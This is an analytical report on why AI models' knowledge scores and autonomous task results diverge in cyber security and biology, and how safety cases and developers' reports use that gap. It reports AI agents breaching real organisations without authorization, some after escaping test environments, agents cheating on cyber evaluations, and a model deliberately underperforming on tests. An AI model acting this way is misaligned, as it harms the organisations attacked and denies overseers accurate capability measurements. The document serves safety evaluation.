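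Even so, wrong advice doesn't prove that the models lacked the knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models available in the laboratory trial, scored 0.96 on ABC-Bench's fragment task, where it worked as an agent and could use code. Zhang and colleagues' participants, who could program, also did well on that task with models of the same generation. Choosing among 17 ready-made fragments is a different problem from designing new ones, but both require comparing long sequences exactly, which is much easier with a program than in a written reply. Some of the bad advice may have come from using a chatbot for a job that needed software. If so, the models had an ability that they could show as agents but not in chat, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

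Researchers could test this with little extra work by using the saved transcripts. They could give the same models the novices' original questions again, once unchanged and once with the full sequence files and a tool for analysing them. If the answers became correct with these additions, the models had lacked data or tools. If they stayed wrong, the models probably lacked the knowledge. An expert could also rewrite the questions to show how much the novices' wording had worsened the answers.

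Rodriguez and colleagues show that the 2026 models gave more accurate advice than those of mid-2025, and that one 2026 model recommended the correct fragments and method. When a newer model correctly answers a novice's question, the question must have contained enough information, so the earlier bad advice was due to the older model's limitations. Better advice should help most in DNA assembly, where bad advice did the most visible damage. It may help less with virus production if physical skill was the main obstacle there.

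### Missing trials

No published laboratory trial appears to have given novices 2026 models, so nobody knows whether the better advice leads to more finished experiments. Anthropic has tested PhD-level biologists with a 2026 model, but they wrote plans rather than doing laboratory work. People with some training might benefit more than novices, because they can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions. Active Site says future trials could include PhD students.

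Chemistry has no comparable public trial either, although Active Site lists chemical synthesis among the practical skills that its method could cover.

In cyber security, a suitable trial would randomly assign novices to use either a model or only the internet, and score them on a complete task in a practice network. No public trial of that size and design seems to exist. Its results would be easier to interpret than those of a laboratory trial, because typing commands takes no special physical skill. If novices with a model failed, researchers could check the transcripts to see whether they had asked poor questions or received bad advice. Researchers could also have the same model attempt the task as an agent. If it failed where novices using it had succeeded, that would be good evidence that its failure as an agent masked its competence.

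## How the cyber gap changed across model generations

Cyber security has no trial of that kind, but it has the best public record of how much agents have improved. The agents in CAIBench and DeepRed failed most of the harder hacking challenges. By December 2026, two models had broken into a well-protected simulated company network in every attempt they finished.

### Two simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has used one simulated attack, The Last Ones, to compare models over time. The agent starts with access to a company network of about 20 machines and must complete a chain of 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, describes the first complete attacks. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*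 added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the open-weight model Kimi K3, and CAISI (2026) compares it with the leading US models. Agents could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Reported | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
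| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | not reported | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | not reported | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 (the two best) |

Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of its ten attempts, which account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. The other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, not many more than Opus 4.6 averaged. Most of the improvement in the average therefore came from the three complete attacks.

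Ten attempts are too few to measure small differences. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a 45% chance of success in each attempt, their totals would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. However, the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated network that includes industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed to finish it, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers, so its failure isn't evidence that it lacked knowledge of industrial systems.

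In December, AISI published results for a harder network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the network.

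GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completes The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The model did much worse on Zero Energy, so either result alone could mislead readers about how far the gap has closed. Neither result compares the model with professionals, since the 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate rather than a measured time.

Other tests also show large improvements. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that average success on complete attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any of the company's "Elite" challenges, which involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Earlier models were tested on CyberGym, a benchmark built from known flaws in real software. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score in the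 first version of the CyberGym paper, 11.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4 later reached 17.9%. Both models are older than any known to have completed The Last Ones.

### The same model with a larger budget

The best clue to what closed the gap comes from testing one model with different computing budgets, which leaves its stored knowledge unchanged. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, but all ten would have counted as failures if AISI had stopped them at 10 million tokens.

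Larger token budgets also helped with shorter hacking challenges. AISI measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to complete it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, called its time horizon. One recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task.

Failure on a small token budget is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge for a task. Nor does it prove the model had all that knowledge at the start if it succeeds with a larger budget, because a longer attempt gives it more chances to succeed by luck. If an agent had an independent 10% chance of success in every 10 million tokens, it would succeed in 41% of attempts with 50 million tokens (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41).

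*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt with several shorter ones on five benchmarks outside cyber security. Splitting the budget worked worst on tasks where the agent's earlier actions change its environment, such as software engineering. Network attacks also work this way, so luck probably explains only part of the improvement.

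An agent can also learn during the attempt. In Zero Energy, the Astra models had no internet access and received only the goal. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. If an agent finds out by experiment how an unfamiliar system behaves, then strictly speaking it started with a knowledge shortfall and overcame it during the attempt.

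An attacker could pay for an agent to find missing facts, which weakens any argument that a model is incapable of an attack because it lacks knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168.

Older models benefited much less from larger token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes a joint study with Irregular, reports that many of them stopped improving early because they struggled to keep track of their progress, recover from failures and plan far ahead. Models released since November 2025 kept improving for longer, and about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The older models' weaknesses support masked competence because they are general ones, similar to those Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw in the DeepRed logs.

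AISI's scaffold may also have contributed, because it summarised earlier work so that the agent could continue after filling its working memory. AISI can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the model. But when it compared old and new models in the same type of scaffold, the newer ones made better use of the extra tokens.

More tokens do not fully make up for a weaker model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, found that performance eventually levelled off for models from every release period, and that models trained with more computing power scored higher at any token budget. The extra training could have improved their knowledge, reasoning or skill as agents.

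### What changed between generations

The comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is weaker evidence about the cause, even though the difference on Zero Energy was as large as it could be. A newer model may know more about software flaws, reason better, have had more training in using tools, and work better with the scaffold. Testers can keep the scaffold and budget the same, but they can't undo the developer's changes to the model.

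The record of an attempt often doesn't show why a model failed, either. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached step 11 of The Last Ones by much the same path as Opus 4.6, then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that such a stall might occur because a model lacks the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long attack.

A newer model can also have a higher average score but do worse on some tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. Similarly, in the memory experiment, the newer Gemini model usually got past the point where the older one failed, but then failed later. No single explanation is likely to fit every task.

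AISI attributes the growth in cyber ability largely to general improvements in areas such as autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, much of the improvement came from outside the domain, as masked competence predicts. However, a model that gets better at programming also learns a good deal about how programs fail, which is part of what a security tester needs to know.

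OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives better evidence that newer models haven't simply memorised more solutions. OpenAI worried that its models might have seen the answers to an existing test of whether they could exploit browser flaws, so it built a new one from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had previously disclosed. It can't have copied those from a published solution, although it probably needed a lot of knowledge about browsers to find them.

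### Knowledge scores that were already high

Written tests can also help explain why models improved at autonomous cyber tasks. If models already knew the subject and their test scores stayed flat while their autonomous success rose, the improvement probably came from something other than greater knowledge.

In 2025, leading models already scored close to 90% or better on CyberMetric, which tests general cyber knowledge, but AISI reported no complete attack on The Last Ones until April 2026. A lack of such knowledge is therefore unlikely to have held earlier frontier models back.

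But those scores had little room left to rise, so they would look flat even if the models were learning a great deal about less familiar systems. Earlier models did badly on Fortinet's products in CyberCertBench, for example, and newer models may know much more about them.

Researchers could test why the gap narrowed by giving the CyberCertBench questions to Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and the Astra models, whose results on autonomous tasks AISI has published. If these models scored barely higher than earlier ones on the specialised questions, that would be good evidence that better reasoning or agent skills closed most of the gap. A large rise would be harder to interpret, because the same training could have improved both knowledge and agent skills. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

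### Break-ins at real organisations

In 2026, AI agents also entered real systems without authorization, in several cases after escaping from test environments. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reached its production database. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* also reports that four versions of Claude breached other organisations' systems.

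These incidents show that some agents can break into real systems, so the successes in simulated networks can't all be due to the artificial setting.

The incidents don't provide a success rate, because nobody has published how many real systems the agents tried and failed to enter, and the 100 notifications concern unauthorized activity, which may not mean a successful break-in. The targets were also not a random sample of organisations. If the agents tended to choose systems that looked easy to enter, their record would be little evidence of how they would perform against better-defended ones.

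Cheating can also distort the simulated results. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that takes a shortcut may finish a task without using the skill the task was meant to test, so testers need to read the records of successful attempts as well as failed ones.

### What simulated networks leave out

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, it contains a planted route to the goal, and agents aren't penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automated protection and no planted route, but it still has no security team to respond to an attack. The lack of a team could matter a lot, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which would give a competent team plenty of time to notice. Neither network tests whether an agent would succeed if people were looking for it and shutting down its access.

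Zero Energy was also easier than AISI intended. A configuration error gave the models too much initial access to internal systems, and AISI had to switch off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation. The models' usual safeguards against cyber misuse were also off. That is appropriate for measuring ability, but an attacker using the public version would first have to get past them.

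Some real networks may be easier to attack than Zero Energy, which was small and had no real users, old equipment or cloud services that might give an attacker another way in. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, suggested that Zero Energy may be more secure than many companies' networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own, but says the Zero Energy result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

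### Whether biology and chemistry will follow

AISI warns against generalizing from its comparison of open and closed models on cyber tasks to other capabilities. One reason is that hacking gives an agent unusually quick feedback. A command works or fails within seconds, so the agent can use a larger computing budget to try something else. AISI expects extra computing to help less where feedback is absent, delayed or unreliable. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, models stopped improving within the usual budget.

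Some biology tasks, like hacking, let an agent test its work and try again. For example, an agent that programs a laboratory robot can use a simulator. But in a real laboratory, a mistake may not become visible for days, and every failed attempt uses up materials. An agent could spend far more tokens on planning without learning whether the plan works.

The cyber results therefore give some reason to expect progress on biology tasks that an agent can do and check on a computer, but little basis for forecasting success in a laboratory. Chemistry has no public series of autonomous tasks that could show whether progress there has been similar.

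Researchers could test part of this forecast by repeating existing biology tasks with larger token budgets. The design strategy task in ABLE would suit this because agents did badly on it even though they didn't have to run any biological software. If the same model did much better with ten times as many tokens, it could already find and combine the relevant studies but had needed more tokens to do so. If it used the extra tokens and its score barely changed, the problem would more likely be a lack of knowledge or judgement, provided that the marking hadn't penalised sound strategies.

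## How safety cases and developers' reports use the gap

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone has run most of these experiments, so they rely on the scores they have. In 2025, some cited poor results on autonomous tasks as evidence that a model's cyber skills were not dangerous. In biology, they were already moving towards stronger precautions because of high scores on written tests.

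### The cyber inability argument

Goemans and colleagues describe how a developer could argue that a model can't cause unacceptable cyber harm. The developer starts with a risk model, which combines an attacker, a kind of harm and a target. In their main example, the attacker has technical skills but no security training and wants to exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer must show that the model can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or higher. The developer considers the easiest attacks first, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

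The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one on finding weaknesses and one on exploiting them, with no knowledge questions. Testers compare the results with what each type of attacker could achieve without the model, so a low success rate isn't reassuring by itself. For example, if apprentices solved 8% of a very hard set without the model, a model that enabled a non-expert to solve 10% would have crossed the threshold.

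Goemans and colleagues describe three ways to run the tasks. An agent can work alone, an agent can work with hints or supervision from a tester, or people can solve the tasks while chatting with the model. Experiments with people show how far a model lowers the skill an attacker needs. Automated tests are still needed because a skilled attacker might build an agent that does better than the attacker could by chatting. The developer chooses the setups that fit the risk model, and together the results must show that the attacker stays below the threshold.

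A model with high knowledge scores and low autonomous scores would therefore not pass on those results alone. The low scores would support the claim about agents if elicitation was adequate. The claim about people would need its own experiment, and the high knowledge scores would be a reason to expect the model could help them. A reviewer could record those high scores as a *defeater*, a stated reason why the evidence may not support a claim.

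The experiment with people is the hardest part to supply because it is expensive and the participants may lack a real attacker's determination. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that an inability argument is less credible without reliable data from such an experiment. They also warn that commercial pressure could lead testers to choose tasks on which the model does badly. The gap makes this easier, since autonomous tasks will often give a more reassuring result than questions on the same subject.

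### Which scores count in developers' reports

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reviewed reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI cited low autonomous scores as evidence that its models were not dangerous in cyber security. It said the models didn't succeed often enough at professional-level hacking challenges and couldn't solve realistic network scenarios unless testers supplied the solver code. Anthropic also treated network challenges as key indicators of catastrophic risk.

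In biology, o3 did well on all four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting that OpenAI reported. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, which is its threshold for High capability. In July 2025 it classified ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a browser and other tools, as High as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice that much, but it no longer treated doubt about practical ability as a reason to keep a model below the threshold.

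Anthropic had reasoned similarly in May, when it applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out the risk those protections address.

The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) show that by late 2026 the company was using separate biology tests for its High level and the more serious Critical level. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, all four tests of whether a model could help a novice were written tests, so a poor score on autonomous tasks could not have offset their results. The tests for GPT-Rosalind-6 also include research problems such as predicting a protein's function.

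In cyber security, OpenAI no longer treats a moderate autonomous score as reassuring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI classifies GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra for security work, as Critical. The model scored only 48.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether it can exploit a specified weakness in a remote target. But OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox and to write working exploits for 948 weaknesses in the Linux kernel. These successes are evidence of a dangerous capability even if the model fails many other tasks.

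Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks later, in its report on Claude Opus 5.5, it reached the same conclusion, partly because several weaknesses it considered disqualifying for CB-2 had not improved. Anthropic therefore relies on safeguards for CB-1 and no longer argues that the models lack the capability, but it still makes that argument for CB-2.

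The evidence for Mythos 5.2, released in November, comes from people who used the model rather than from a low autonomous score. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

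Anthropic says some of the teams' problems came from its software products and from tool use, not necessarily from the model's abilities. It also describes subtle but pervasive failures in the model's judgement, such as citing barely relevant literature and overestimating how novel a minor variation is. These failures are stronger evidence that the model is below CB-2, because better software could remove the other problems. If the software and tool-use problems also lowered the feasibility scores, the model may be more useful than the scores indicate.

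Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2 but objects that Anthropic has not clearly said what higher number would have triggered it. Comparisons over time are also difficult because Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons shortly before these reports (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 2026).

### Criticisms and replies

Stein-Perlman makes the same complaint about the 2025 reports. Developers often published strong results and then concluded that a model was safe without explaining why. For example, OpenAI's Deep Research agent solved 70% of the professional-level hacking challenges, but OpenAI didn't say what score would indicate danger. Google DeepMind gave scores on six multiple-choice biology tests without comparing them with human scores.

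Stein-Perlman also complains of weak elicitation. Anthropic scored a version of Claude Sonnet at 0.21 on one set of AI research tasks, though the independent testing organisation METR had earlier scored the same version at 0.51. Google DeepMind raised a score on its own AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman admits to picking striking examples, and these don't concern biology or hacking. But the Claude Sonnet scores show that two competent teams can get very different results from the same model, which should worry anyone who relies on a low score.

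In a comment on the post, one reader defended setting demanding thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require long-term memory or continued learning, so a high score is weak evidence that a model is useful in real work. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but the reader could not explain why, in that case, Anthropic had judged one Claude 4 model potentially dangerous and the other not.

The developers have addressed parts of these criticisms. Google DeepMind recalculated its own result and corrected it. Anthropic said its AI research scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but did not give the explanation Stein-Perlman wanted.

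Epoch AI criticises the biology tests for leaving out physical obstacles. Someone making a biological weapon would need not only hands-on skill but also a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Tests of written work barely measure whether a model helps someone get one. Anthropic conceded in its report on Claude 4 that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into real uplift, and said it had funded longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skills.

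Some thresholds are also hard to interpret. Anthropic set one at five times the performance of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so people using a model would have to score 125%, which is impossible if scores are capped at 100%.

Epoch AI nevertheless considers Anthropic's decision to strengthen its protections largely justified. The tests made it plausible that Claude Opus 4 could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon, so Anthropic couldn't rule out the risk, even though the tests didn't demonstrate it. Epoch AI also considers a poor score on a written biology test a good sign that a model adds little risk, but finds a high score ambiguous.

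This seems to conflict with Barnett and Thiergart's view that a failed test is weak evidence that a capability is absent. The kind of test explains much of the difference. Written questions require few agent skills, so if a model answers them badly without refusing, it probably can't give a novice good answers either. Failure on an autonomous task has many more possible causes.

Barnett and Thiergart think tests for misuse could in principle be adequate, but only if testers are better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. A developer can gain an advantage by testing a version of the model without safety training or by training the model specifically for the dangerous task. That advantage disappears if attackers get the model's weights, which are available immediately when the model is open-weight. An agent might also learn a missing skill from information it meets during a task,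 so it could still complete the whole task after failing each component separately.

They also doubt that developers can rely on high knowledge scores as an early warning that leaves time to prepare safeguards against dangerous autonomous ability. The scores and the ability could rise together, or the interval between them could be shorter than the time between tests.

In *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, guidance from RAND, Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026) call tests of biology agents promising but sensitive to interpretation. What the results imply about risk depends on choices, often left implicit, about how to define, design, run, score and document the tests. Under the strict marking of RAND's own EVEscape test, for example, one small calculation error and a complete misunderstanding of the code both counted as failure, so the success rate alone can't distinguish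 them.

### One model and three threats

Suppose a model beats most experts at troubleshooting but completes only 10% of a set of autonomous tasks. How reassuring the 10% is depends on who would carry out the attack. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) distinguishes between testing a model, a configured system, a set of safeguards and the effect of AI access on human performance. The 10% is a result for a configured system, so it doesn't measure what people could do with the model.

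The gap is most relevant to the threat of the model acting alone. Even then, its importance depends on how the model's successes are spread across tasks. If the model always completes the same tenth of the tasks, repeating the others won't help. If it has an independent 10% chance of success on each attempt at any task, it has a 65% chance of completing a given task at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Stein-Perlman notes that Anthropic once planned to count one success in ten as a pass, because it expected that a model passing 10% of the time could easily improve.

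The developer should next try to elicit better performance, including through repeated attempts and larger token budgets. If the success rate stayed near 10%, the developer would have reasonable evidence that an attacker with similar resources couldn't rely on this agent to do the work unaided. The evidence would be weaker if the developer were worried that the model might pursue its own aims. Barnett and Thiergart point out that such a model could use abilities that testers had failed to elicit, or deliberately do badly in the test.

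In biology, an agent acting alone would also need laboratory equipment. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) says agents may increasingly coordinate whole workflows, including laboratory automation. If the 10% came from computer tasks, the developer would also need to test the agent with automated equipment and harmless materials.

If a novice uses the model, the 10% figure is much less informative, because the person can take over the steps where the agent fails. The troubleshooting score is more relevant, but it doesn't show whether a novice would ask the right questions or recognise a wrong answer, and novices in the 2025 laboratory trial received a lot of wrong advice. If novices completed 5% of the tasks without help, one model might therefore leave them at 5% while another with identical scores could raise them to 25%.

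A randomised trial comparing novices who use this model with novices who have only the internet would distinguish between these cases. Some of the novices should be able to program, because they could then build or repair an agent as well as ask for advice.

An expert can ask precise questions and reject bad answers, so the agent's failures are even less of an obstacle. But the expert already has much of the knowledge that a troubleshooting test measures, so a model's high score on it needn't mean much uplift. The main benefit might be saved time. Suppose a task takes an expert 20 hours, and setting up the agent and checking its work takes one hour. If the agent has a 10% chance of success, it saves two hours on average, or one hour after subtracting the setup and checking. The saving would be larger if the expert could use parts of the failed attempts.

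Testing this threat requires one group of experts to work on difficult problems with the model and another without it, while graders judge the quality of the results without knowing which group produced them. The time estimates for Mythos 5.2 can't replace this comparison because they came from graders' judgement. The problems should include some that the experts can't already solve, because saving time on routine work is a different risk from making new work possible.

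### The cost of each mistake

If a developer assumes that a model has a capability even when it fails the test for it, no test result can support a claim that the model lacks that capability. Barnett and Thiergart are right that a failed test can't prove inability, but it can make inability more likely. Suppose a developer starts with a 50% belief that a model has a dangerous capability. A thorough test would detect the capability 80% of the time if the model has it, and never if the model lacks it. After a failed test, the probability that the model has the capability falls to 17% (0.1/0.6). If poor elicitation reduced the detection rate to 20%, the probability would fall only to 44% (0.4/0.9). Assuming that the model has the capability despite every failure amounts to setting the detection rate at zero, which leaves the probability at 50%.

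This mistake could also lead developers to restrict every model that does well on written questions, even for researchers with legitimate work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem for governments, which may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early but leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

The opposite mistake is to assume that every failure shows a lack of knowledge. A developer might conclude from the 10% score that users could learn little from the model, and release it with weak safeguards. If most of the failures came from errors that a user could correct, the developer would have underestimated uplift and might not find out until after the release.

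A developer could guard against both mistakes by stating before the tests what would change its decision, as Stein-Perlman asks. For the model with the 10% success rate, the developer could commit to dropping the claim about agents if the agent matched the apprentices' score with ten times the token budget. It could also commit to running the novice trial whatever the agent scored.
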